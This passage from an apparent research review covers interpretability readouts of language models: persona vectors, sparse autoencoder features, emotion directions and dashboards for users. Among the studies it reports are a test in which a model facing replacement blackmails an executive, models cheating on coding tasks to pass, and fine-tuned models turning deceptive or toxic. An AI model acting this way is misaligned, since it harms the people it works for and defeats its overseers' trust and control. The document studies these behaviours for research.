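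The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This result is a little weaker because nine of the misaligned models had also been used to rank the features. However, the feature also separated the models trained on subtly wrong advice, which had not been used for the ranking. It became clearly more active before the tests detected misbehaviour, when only 5% of the training examples were bad. Misbehaviour appeared in the tests at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

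The researchers already knew that the models misbehaved, and they had prompts that triggered the misbehaviour. Someone who didn't suspect a problem would have neither advantage, so the researchers repeated the ranking using only the bad training data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person reading through those 100 might have noticed them, but the study doesn't show how to tell which features affect behaviour without knowing the behaviour in advance.

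### The model's character by both routes

"Evil" was one of the original persona vectors, so a list of traits could also have detected the change in GPT-4o. The dictionary revealed a finer distinction that such a list would probably have missed. Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in the sarcasm features and gave more satirical or absurd answers. Models trained on subtly wrong advice showed more activity in a feature for understatement. A single score for "evil" would not distinguish a model that plays a cartoon villain from one that plays down a danger, and a user would need to know which they were talking to.

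Directions built from role-play worked better for measurement than sparse autoencoder features. *Neural Transparency* checked persona scores against intended levels of a trait, and none of these studies did the same for the toxic persona feature. Lu and colleagues ran the same roles and questions through three models, so they could compare the models directly, which features tied to a single dictionary don't allow. They also had 912,000 replies from which to establish a normal range, which is needed to identify unusual values.

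None of this work compares the two approaches on the same model. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) compares them for the Big Five traits in an 8-billion-parameter model, but only for steering. Zhang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that describe the same situation but differ in how the person behaves, for instance as an extravert or an introvert. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how much more often each was active for one side of the pairs than the other. Because steering with a high-ranked feature did not always change the model's replies, they tested each candidate at a range of steering strengths and kept only those whose effect on the replies changed steadily with the strength.

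The sparse autoencoder features that had passed a steering test shifted the model's answers to a personality questionnaire in both directions for most traits, and hardly harmed its ability to answer. Steering with a difference-of-means direction worked less well. It left about 20% of the questions without a valid answer for conscientiousness and extraversion, and the model produced almost nothing meaningful for neuroticism. However, this direction had not been selected through a steering test and was used at only one strength. A weaker setting might have avoided the meaningless output. The study therefore supports using features that have passed a steering test to control a model's personality, but it does not settle which method is better at detecting that personality.

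### Whose emotion is it?

A model's state should change more quickly than its character. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text, because these could carry unrelated information.

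In one test, the directions responded to danger that the user's emotional words didn't express. The user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, a dangerous amount, the score for "terrified" rose in the later layers, although the user still expressed only relief.

To test whether the readings separate the user's state from the Assistant's, the researchers wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different mood from the user's, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. Readings at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with readings at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply. The readings at the colon were better predictors of the readings during the reply, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.59 for those at the end of the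 user's message. The researchers used the same direction in both places, so the separation comes from where they took the reading. A display that averaged the readings over the whole conversation would therefore mix the user's state with the Assistant's.

The researchers then had a model write dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly assigned emotion, and computed directions for each speaker's emotion on each speaker's turns. Of the four resulting sets of directions, two pairs turned out to be nearly the same:

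| | On the user's turns | On the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion of the user | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Emotion of the Assistant | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The "present speaker" directions were almost perpendicular to the "other speaker" ones, so the model keeps the two parties' emotions separate, but according to who is speaking at the moment. When the researchers replaced the user and the Assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got very similar directions. They found none reserved for the Assistant, although they can't rule out that one exists. Working out whose emotion is represented, which was already a problem for the user's mood, therefore requires knowing both the direction and whose turn it is.

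The emotion directions also strongly affected what the Assistant did. In one test, the model learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the man in charge is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The researchers steered an earlier version of the model because the final version recognised the test too often to resort to blackmail.

| Steering, at 5% of the usual size of an activation | Share of runs with blackmail |
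|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the mood is good or bad. The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when they steered strongly against "desperate" to about 70% when they steered strongly towards it. In one of these runs, the model cheated without any visible sign of desperation in its text, which is the kind of case where a readout would be useful.

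*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions whether Sofroniew and colleagues should call what they found in Claude "functional emotions". It points out that human emotions have variable neural signatures, unlike the uniform directions found in Claude. It also argues that the directions change the output but don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation the way an emotion does in an animal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude feels anything. The criticism is more relevant to what a display should call these readings than to whether they predict behaviour.

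### Whether the model knows

Knowledge is the part of the self-model that researchers can give something like a true label, because they can ask the model for facts and check its answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features for whether a model recognises a person, film or other named thing. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the search as ranking features by how well their strength on the last token of a name separates names the model knows, such as "Harry Potter", from invented ones, such as "Jaime Vasquez".

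Ferrando and colleagues found that these features influence whether the chat model refuses to answer, although the dictionary came from the base model. Chat training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism. The features also interfere with the attention steps that normally carry facts about the named thing to the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer.

The features may detect famous names rather than the model's own knowledge. Famous people are usually also the ones the model knows about, so telling these explanations apart would require exceptions, such as a person who became famous after the training data ended or an obscure person about whom the model can recall many facts. The features' effect on refusals suggests that they detect knowledge, because the model uses them to determine whether it can answer. The search for the features started with two labelled groups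 of names, so researchers could have trained a linear probe on the same data.

### A villain's lines and the system itself

The toxic persona feature is most active on quotations from unpleasant characters, and the emotion directions come from stories about invented people, so these readouts may describe only the text rather than the model itself. The same doubt applies to persona vectors, even though they are built from the model's own replies. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built 385 trait directions from first-person replies by Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers then ran the quoted lines of 256 fictional characters through the model, none of whom they had used to build the directions. The readings agreed with existing personality profiles of these characters, although the lines contained almost no trait words. So a direction learned from the model's replies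 also reflects the personality of someone whose words the model is only processing.

Lu and colleagues found something similar for the Assistant Axis. They steered two base models, which had never been trained to be AI assistants, as the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the completions describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The direction already represented helpful humans before post-training, which seems to have associated the AI assistant with it.

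None of these directions appears to represent "this system" specifically. But a language model writes the Assistant's words with the same mechanisms it uses for any other character, so a general direction for villains could still determine how the Assistant behaves. The blackmail experiment shows that a direction learned from stories about other people can do this. Like all steering experiments, it doesn't show whom the direction is about when it is measured without steering.

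Keeping the text the same and changing the model gives better evidence on that point. Sofroniew and colleagues gave identical prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training and measured emotion scores just before the reply. Post-training raised the scores for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowered those for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The changes were similar on neutral and emotionally difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must come from the model, provided that the directions kept their meaning during post-training. It may still reflect the tone of the planned reply more than any lasting state.

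OpenAI's early warning supports the same conclusion. Models trained on 5% bad data still passed the test for misalignment, so villainous language in their replies probably doesn't explain the increased activity. Training also seems to have changed which character was played by o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. After OpenAI's researchers rewarded it for wrong answers, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT", where the original model had referred to ChatGPT.

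Fiction remains the hardest case because if a user asks for a villain's monologue, the villain speaks on the Assistant's turn, so the turn no longer shows whose character or emotion the readout has found. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a probe for the emotion a speaker has throughout a conversation, whatever they are talking about. Their dialogues included speakers who hid their emotion and speakers who wrote a story about something else. In the story condition, the probe picked the correct emotion from 15 options in 76% of held-out examples, compared with 7% by chance.

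On ordinary documents, however, the probe's scores were very low, and the highest-scoring passages contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues. If the model keeps track of a lasting emotion for each character, it may not store it along a single direction, or it may retrieve it from earlier tokens only when needed. A linear readout of one activation would miss it in either case.

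## Can the name given to a discovered feature be trusted?

A language model usually writes the names of a dictionary's features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for this *automated interpretation*, which several later studies adopted. It has four steps:

1. The researchers run the model and its dictionary over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active.
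2. For each feature, they sample 40 active snippets of 32 tokens and mark the active tokens with their strengths.
3. A second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the snippets and writes a short name.
4. A scoring model gets the name and some new snippets, half of them active, and predicts which ones activate the feature.

The *detection* score is the share of correct predictions in the last step, where guessing gives 0.5. In *fuzzing*, the scoring model is given snippets with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are in the right places. In *simulation*, an older and more expensive method, the scoring model predicts the feature's strength on every token. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 names fit the texts. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

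The short snippets make it hard to recognize features that represent the user. If a user reveals her age gradually over ten messages, no 32-token snippet contains all the evidence, so the name given to a feature that tracks her age will describe whatever words are nearby. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to miss such long-range features.

### A name that fits only the strongest texts

Suppose the naming model receives only the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and all of them are by pupils worrying about exams. It names the feature "teenagers talking about school". The scoring model then receives 100 new texts that activate the feature, drawn from the full range of activation strengths.

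| Strength of the feature | Typical text | Active texts | Texts the name fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 10% | A pupil worried about an exam | 10 | 10 |
| Next 30% | A pupil or a parent asking about homework | 30 | 21 |
| Weakest 60% | A teacher's timetable, a news report about a school | 60 | 15 |

The name fits 46 of the 100 active texts. If the scoring model also correctly rejects 96 of 100 inactive texts, the detection score is (46 + 96)/200 = 0.71. If the active texts included only those that activate the feature most strongly, the score would be 0.98, and the test would not reveal that the feature probably tracks schools.

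Paulo and colleagues found this pattern in real features. Names written from the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive texts than names written from the whole range of activity, but worse on weakly active texts. Some of the names written from the whole range were too vague to be useful.

A vague name can still score well. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature that is active in news phrases such as "said in a statement". Its generated name is "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers", which would fit much English text. The name has a detection score of 0.84, but the active texts in that test all came from the stronger half of the feature's range.

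A display shows users a feature's name whenever the feature is active, so the most important number for a display is the share of activating texts that the name fits. In the invented example, this share is 46%, although the overall score is 0.71. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 0.74 for its names and describes most of them as faithful, but this share is only 64%. A display could ignore weak activity, but it would then miss some users to whom the name applies.

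### The scores are noisy too

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features from each of two models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

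An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and an ICC near 0 means that a feature's score under one condition is almost no guide to its score under another. Detection was the most stable method overall. When the researchers reworded the names, its ICC was 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other. When they drew a new random sample from the same collection of texts, it fell to 0.18 and 0.07. The ten best-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

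The average score of a whole dictionary stayed fairly stable, which is reassuring for comparing dictionaries. But a dashboard relies on a few particular features, and the scores of individual features varied more. Testing each name on more texts should make those scores steadier. Fuzzing, which agreed best with human raters in the earlier study, was unreliable here even when only the wording of the name changed.

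### A race feature in hospital notes

The most detailed case of a feature for a personal attribute comes from medicine, although the attribute belongs to a patient described in the text, not to the user. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, studied the 2B and 9B chat versions of Gemma 2 with published Gemma Scope dictionaries. They took hospital discharge summaries of patients who identified as Black or white, recorded each feature's highest activation in each summary, and trained a sparse linear probe on these activations to predict race. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race.

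The public names were often wrong for medical text. A feature that Neuronpedia lists as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements, and one supposedly about highway development was active on words such as "bypass". These names may be reasonable for the web text they came from, but they would make no sense on a hospital dashboard. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had Llama 3.1 70B rename the features from clinical notes.

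In both models, the feature that best predicted race got a name about African-American ethnicity. By itself, it ranked a random Black patient's summary above a random white patient's 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one. It was active on "Black" and "African-American", and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension. It was also active on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. These stigmatising associations are not in the name, and Ahsan and Wallace found them by reading the texts.

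To test whether the feature affects answers, they steered the models while asking whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. The models also identified the patient as Black in 100% and 78% of these answers, but none of their written explanations gave race as a reason. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed that share of "yes" answers by −1 and 9 points.

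The comparison between the two races is not quite fair. Ahsan and Wallace found no middle-layer feature that was active only on white as a race, so they steered towards "white" in later layers and, in the larger model, with a much higher steering factor. Those later-layer features were also active on phrases such as "white blood cell". Also, if a direction is active on gunshot wounds as well as on race, adding it may introduce violence directly. The steering result shows that the direction is harmful, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from race alone.

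Removing the feature reduced stereotyping when the models invented a patient with a given condition:

| Condition | Model | Share of invented patients who are Black | After an instruction to avoid stereotypes | After removing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

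This advantage disappeared on more realistic tasks. The models had to judge from a real hospital course whether a patient was at risk of a condition, or decide whether to offer pain medication in a written case. Ahsan and Wallace changed only the patient's stated race, and in the pain cases the name as well, and measured the effect on the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Race made a significant difference in all five combinations of model and task.

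Removing all the race-related features found in each model, seven in the smaller and nine in the larger, changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by 0.01% to 2.9%. The racial gap stayed the same in three of the five combinations and shrank slightly in two. Removing race features from five layers at once worked no better. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of the five combinations, though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

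Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model's representation of race may be more dispersed in realistic cases and entangled with clinical concepts. If so, switching off an accurately named race feature on a dashboard could mislead people into thinking the model had stopped using race.

### One attribute, many features

The seven race features in the smaller model resemble *feature splitting*, in which a dictionary divides one attribute among several narrower features. A "teenage user" feature might split into one for pupils with exams and another for young gamers, and a display based only on the first would miss the gamers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied splitting with the first letters of words, where the right answer is known. One Gemma Scope dictionary had one feature for tokens that begin with a capital "L" and another for tokens that begin with a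 lowercase "l".

One way to detect feature splitting is to train a probe on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. An extra feature counts as part of the split if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splitting is manageable because the parts are usually recognisable and a designer can combine them.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose a model has one direction $g$ for "the user is a child" and a perpendicular direction $s$ for "the user asks about primary-school homework", and that the second never occurs without the first. A dictionary can represent a child with homework in two ways:

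$$x = 1 \cdot g + 1 \cdot s \qquad \text{or} \qquad x = 1 \cdot (g + s)$$

Both solutions rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second uses only one active feature. If 25% of activations involve a child and 5% involve a child with homework, the first solution uses 0.30 active features on average and the second uses 0.25. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "homework" feature that includes the "child" direction and a "child" feature that stays off whenever homework comes up. A display that read the "child" feature would show nothing for children who mentioned homework, even though mentioning it is clear evidence that they are children.

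Chanin and colleagues used the same rates in a simulation, and the dictionary learned the second solution. They also found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. One feature is active on most tokens that start with "s" (F1 score 0.81) but not on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The "short" feature's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's does, but it is about five times as strong on that token, so it contributes a similar amount. When the researchers removed that part of its direction, the feature no longer affected the model's spelling answer. The model still had the information that "short" starts with "s", although the feature with the matching name was off.

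They measure how common such cases are by dividing the number of absorbed tokens by the number that a linear probe on the raw activations classifies correctly. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. They consider this measure conservative because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely off and a single other feature clearly takes its place.

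Ordinary scores for feature names are poor at detecting absorption, because the name rarely fits a randomly chosen text that doesn't activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked directly for texts that should activate a feature but don't. They gave a language model examples of text that activate the feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many also activated it.

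In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had a name score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the newly generated texts, and 23 (1.7%) on no more than a fifth. Human raters found that the generated texts were good imitations. They judged 79% of the ones that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples.

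The true share of such features may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude almost four-fifths of the features they sampled, which probably left the simpler ones. The excluded features were too rare or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, so even if a larger dictionary contains a feature for a rare user attribute, that feature may detect the attribute less reliably.

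### Two dictionaries, two sets of names

A name can describe a feature well even if that feature doesn't appear in another dictionary for the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on identical data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They matched features one to one between the two dictionaries and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

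| Model | Features per dictionary | Shared by two dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of each dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Shared features tended to have better name scores, but some unshared features also scored well. For example, a feature in one dictionary for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a detection score of 0.865, but its closest counterpart in a second dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words.

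The amount of overlap depends on the type of dictionary. Older ones trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than those trained with a top-k rule, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reported that its training was robust to the random seed. Still, if a "distrustful user" feature appears in one dictionary but not in another, both its presence and its absence are weak evidence about the model.

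*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to trust discovered features. In a large study across models and types of dictionary, the features that reappeared in new training runs carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable features each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms.

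Even the unstable features may reflect something real. Suppose a model represents distrust in a plane rather than along a single direction. One dictionary might describe the plane with a horizontal and a vertical feature, and another with two diagonal ones. No feature in the first has a close match in the second, but each pair spans the same plane. This is a reason to interpret features in groups and to train several dictionaries before displaying any name.

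### Random dictionaries with good names

If a good name shows that a dictionary has found something the model uses, a dictionary with random parts should get much worse names. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ordinary dictionaries, dictionaries with the encoder or decoder fixed at random values, and "soft-frozen" dictionaries whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points.

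For one type of dictionary, the names of the soft-frozen features had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary features. With a completely random encoder, about 30% of the features still got names that scored above 0.7. One of the features with good names in these restricted dictionaries was for words that express kindness and positive traits, which could easily be mistaken for part of a user model.

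These results are less devastating than they sound, because the soft-frozen dictionary can still learn a great deal. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so each can take the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any perpendicular direction that training finds useful. The encoder is also free to learn. Completely random parts did clearly worse at reconstruction, explaining 58% of the variance with a random decoder and 60% with a random encoder, compared with 85% for the ordinary dictionary and 79% for the soft-frozen one.

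Random parts in the dictionary made less difference when the researchers used a single feature to detect a concept such as sentiment or a person's profession. In one comparison, a dictionary with a random decoder and an ordinary one both scored 0.70. Among more than 70,000 features, some can match a concept by chance, which can explain this result. A name can therefore accurately describe the texts that activate a feature even if the model has no corresponding unit.

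A second experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, which made it possible to check which of them a dictionary recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth type, top-k, found 43%.

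Korznikov and colleagues stress that they are criticising the tests, not sparse autoencoders in general. They also cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. An untrained model has learned nothing about people, so interpretable features in one would be another reason not to treat a good name for a feature as evidence that a model represents its user.

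### Newer dictionaries, groups and steering

Newer types of dictionary have not clearly solved these problems. A *Matryoshka* dictionary is trained so that its first features can rebuild the activation reasonably well without the rest, which should favour general concepts. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), simulation scores averaged 0.74 for the innermost features and 0.57 for the outermost, but the dictionary did slightly worse than others on fuzzing. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, Matryoshka was among the three types that missed over 90% of the true directions. The top-k rule did best on that data, although it makes features less stable across training runs.

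Reading features in groups deals with splitting and may help with instability. It deals with absorption only if the group includes the specific features that activate in place of the general one, and the attribute may not appear in those features' names. Ahsan and Wallace selected their seven and nine race features by name, so they would have missed any race information absorbed into a clinical feature.

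Steering a feature shows whether it affects the output, which name scores don't measure. Paulo and colleagues had a language model describe how steering changed the text, then measured how well the change supported the description. Features from a trained dictionary did better on this test than random ones. But features whose names predict their activity well tended to have slightly less interpretable effects, so a feature may need one name for what activates it and another for what it does. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. A display of what the model has detected needs the first kind of name, and one that lets users change the model's behaviour also needs the second.

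### A probe's name can be wrong too

A probe's direction may track something other than the label its trainer chose, so the probe's name can mislead even though, unlike a generated name, it isn't guessed from examples. In the retrained TalkTuner probes, a single emoji changed some readings from "male" to "female", so "gender" was at best an incomplete name.

A probe for race trained on the raw activations from the hospital notes might well have relied on information about cocaine and incarceration too, and its label would still have been "race".

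Researchers could check a probe's label with the method they use to name features. They would collect texts from the whole range of the probe's scores and ask a language model that doesn't know the label to name what the high-scoring texts have in common. If the model answered "emojis and clothes" for a "gender" probe, the probe's designers would need to retrain it or change the label.

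## Which readout can be shown to people who are not experts?

Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner, their prototype dashboard, on 19 students, who used three versions of the chatbot. One was a plain chat window. Another added the dashboard, which showed the probes' readings of the student's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status and updated them during the conversation. The third also let students change a reading and see how the answers changed.

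After six turns, 78% of the readings were correct. Over all turns, 70.4% were correct for men and 58.6% for women. The probes had scored at least 0.91 on role-played conversations, so they did clearly worse with real people. Even 78% may overstate their accuracy, because students differ little in age and education. A display that always showed "adult" and "college or more" would have been right about those two attributes for almost everyone. If it also got half the readings right for gender and socioeconomic status, its average would have been 75%. The gap between men and women is worrying in a tool meant to expose bias, but 19 people are too few to show how large it is.

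The students valued seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), an account from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, reports that seven of the 19 students explicitly mentioned greater transparency. Some felt validated by the readings, while others felt watched and worried about their privacy. One student preferred a user model they could see and adjust over a hidden one. The dashboard increased some students' trust in the chatbot and reduced others'. Lower trust can be a good result, because someone who sees that the chatbot tailored its advice to a wrong guess about their income has a reason to rely on it less.

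The model suggested dresses to one man while the dashboard showed him as female. The reading was wrong about his gender, but it correctly reflected the model's behaviour and explained an otherwise puzzling answer. The 78% figure still counts this as an error, so it combines the model's mistakes about the user with the probe's mistakes about the model, and only the probe's mistakes are faults in the display.

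The study is best seen as a first trial, because the laboratory that built the dashboard also ran it, and students are probably more at ease with a panel of percentages than most chatbot users. The students' reactions show that people like them find such a display interesting and sometimes useful, but not whether it leads to better decisions over weeks of ordinary use.

### More trust without better predictions

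Two later studies showed people the model's own traits instead of the user's. In *Neural Transparency*, 80 people recruited through Prolific, an online research panel, each wrote a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot, then talked to it for up to ten minutes. Before the conversation, about half saw a ring-shaped chart with a wedge for each of 16 traits, such as "empathetic" and "sycophantic". Each wedge showed how strongly the system prompt activated that trait's persona vector.

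Participants who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But they revised their prompts no more often than the control group, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. The only significant difference in the questionnaire was in trust after the conversation, which was 5.60 with the chart and 5.13 without. This is weak evidence, because the study compared the groups on ten measures and trust did not rise significantly more in one group than in the other. If the effect is real, a chart that raises trust without improving predictions could make people less careful.

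The chart also showed less reliable scores as prominently as more reliable ones. The researchers tested the scores on prompts written to express each trait at different levels. The intended level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. One participant asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot wasn't giving them priority, and then received false information. The warning was useful, but the participant couldn't tell from the chart how often such warnings are right.

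In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tried again with 246 American participants, six traits and readings that changed during the conversation. Everyone first talked to a chatbot without a chart. In a second session, one group again had no chart, another had a fixed chart computed from the system prompt, and the rest had a live chart with a history of each trait. After each message, a notice pointed out the trait that had changed most.

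After ten minutes of conversation, participants rated the chatbot on all six traits. Those who had seen a chart gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation closer to the model's average scores, and the live chart helped more than the fixed one. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the model, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while the others showed no significant rise. Karny and colleagues take this as a sign that the charts temper overconfidence, but the evidence is only suggestive, because a significant rise in just one group does not establish that the groups differ.

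The larger problem is that the study measures accuracy against the same scores that the chart displays, so people who have watched the chart will naturally give closer answers. The study argues that participants had to combine readings from the whole conversation, but they could still do this by averaging the scores they saw. One participant ignored the live chart, asked for advice on making friends, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The study counts this as a large error because the model's empathy score was negative on every turn, even though the replies read as supportive. The activations may have revealed something that wasn't visible in the text, or the direction may measure something other than what people mean by empathy. Having independent judges rate the replies without seeing the scores would help to settle this.

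The fixed chart showed one participant that the model was mildly empathetic, but the participant found it "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The live scores, which the participant couldn't see, had moved in the same direction as their opinion. An outdated reading can therefore mislead even if it was correct when the system computed it. In simulated conversations with the assistant persona, messages designed to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages designed to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the model hardly became more sycophantic or the score is insensitive, and a user who sees a low sycophancy score can't tell which.

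### Putting discovered directions in front of users

These studies displayed directions that researchers had chosen and named in advance. No published study seems to have shown lay people sparse autoencoder features while they talked to a language model. The closest is *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), which tested a writing tool with 16 people. The tool finds its directions without labels.

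The tool has a small language model write several versions of the text a user asked for and saves the activations for each. Principal component analysis then finds up to three main directions in those activations. A second language model names each direction, and the user gets a slider for it, with sample text from both ends. Moving the slider steers the model, and the tool highlights what changed in the draft.

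The sliders reduced mental demand, effort and frustration compared with revising by prompts alone, and participants felt about equally successful either way. Fifteen of the 16 participants disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes. This suggests that lay users can benefit from a direction nobody had specified, even when its label is machine-written. Mallavarapu and Gu treat each slider as an "interface hypothesis" that may be mislabelled or redundant, so the user can reset or ignore it.

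That approach works because the user can test the name immediately. If a slider called "warmth" makes the draft longer but no warmer, the user can see that and move it back. Users can't test a reading such as "the model assumes you distrust doctors" in this way. They can check whether they do distrust doctors, but the case of the man who was offered dresses shows that this doesn't establish whether the model assumes it.

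Interfaces that show sparse autoencoder features have had users with more expertise. *ConceptViz* (2025) tested one on 12 computer science students who had all taken part in language model research and knew something about sparse autoencoders. While looking for superheroes, one user found a feature and learned only by deliberately testing it that it was active on franchises such as Harry Potter but not on traditional heroes such as Hercules. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants struggled with some features because they could not interpret them or could not reproduce their behaviour with test sentences.

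*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked 21 people to work out what two features in an image model responded to, then predict their activity on new images. One feature responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. Even with scoring simplified to three levels, participants took 25 minutes on average for the two features. At that rate, checking 50 features active on a single token would take more than ten hours, and features about a user are probably harder to interpret than features for branches and water.

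### What the display needs

Lay users can't investigate each reading, so the designers have to do it beforehand. Experience so far suggests six requirements for a readout shown to lay users. The table compares how well probes, raw dictionary features and descriptions in words (such as those from natural language autoencoders) can meet them.

| Need | Probes | Raw dictionary features | Descriptions in words |
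|---|---|---|---|
| Few items | Designers choose how many | Often dozens active on each token | Up to several paragraphs for one token |
| Plain names | Designers choose them, but must check what the probe tracks | A language model writes them, often about words and punctuation | Easy to read |
| Known error rate | Measurable with labelled conversations | Measurable only after someone collects labels for that feature | Hard to establish for free text |
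| An honest "unknown" | Possible with a separate class or a threshold | An inactive feature is ambiguous | The describing model may fill the gap with a guess |
| A control that works | Possible, but needs its own test | Possible, but the effect may not match the name | Possible by editing the text, with little testing so far |
| Care with sensitive guesses | Designers can leave an attribute out | Sensitive features can appear without warning | Sensitive claims can appear without warning |

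Karny and colleagues limited their chart to six traits because they feared overwhelming people. A display with fewer items is also less likely to contain an error. If each item wrongly appears for 5% of users, and the errors are independent, a display with four items shows at least one false reading to $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19% of users. With 20 items, the share is 64%. Errors on related attributes tend to occur together, which would lower these figures, but updating the display after every message gives each item more chances to be wrong.

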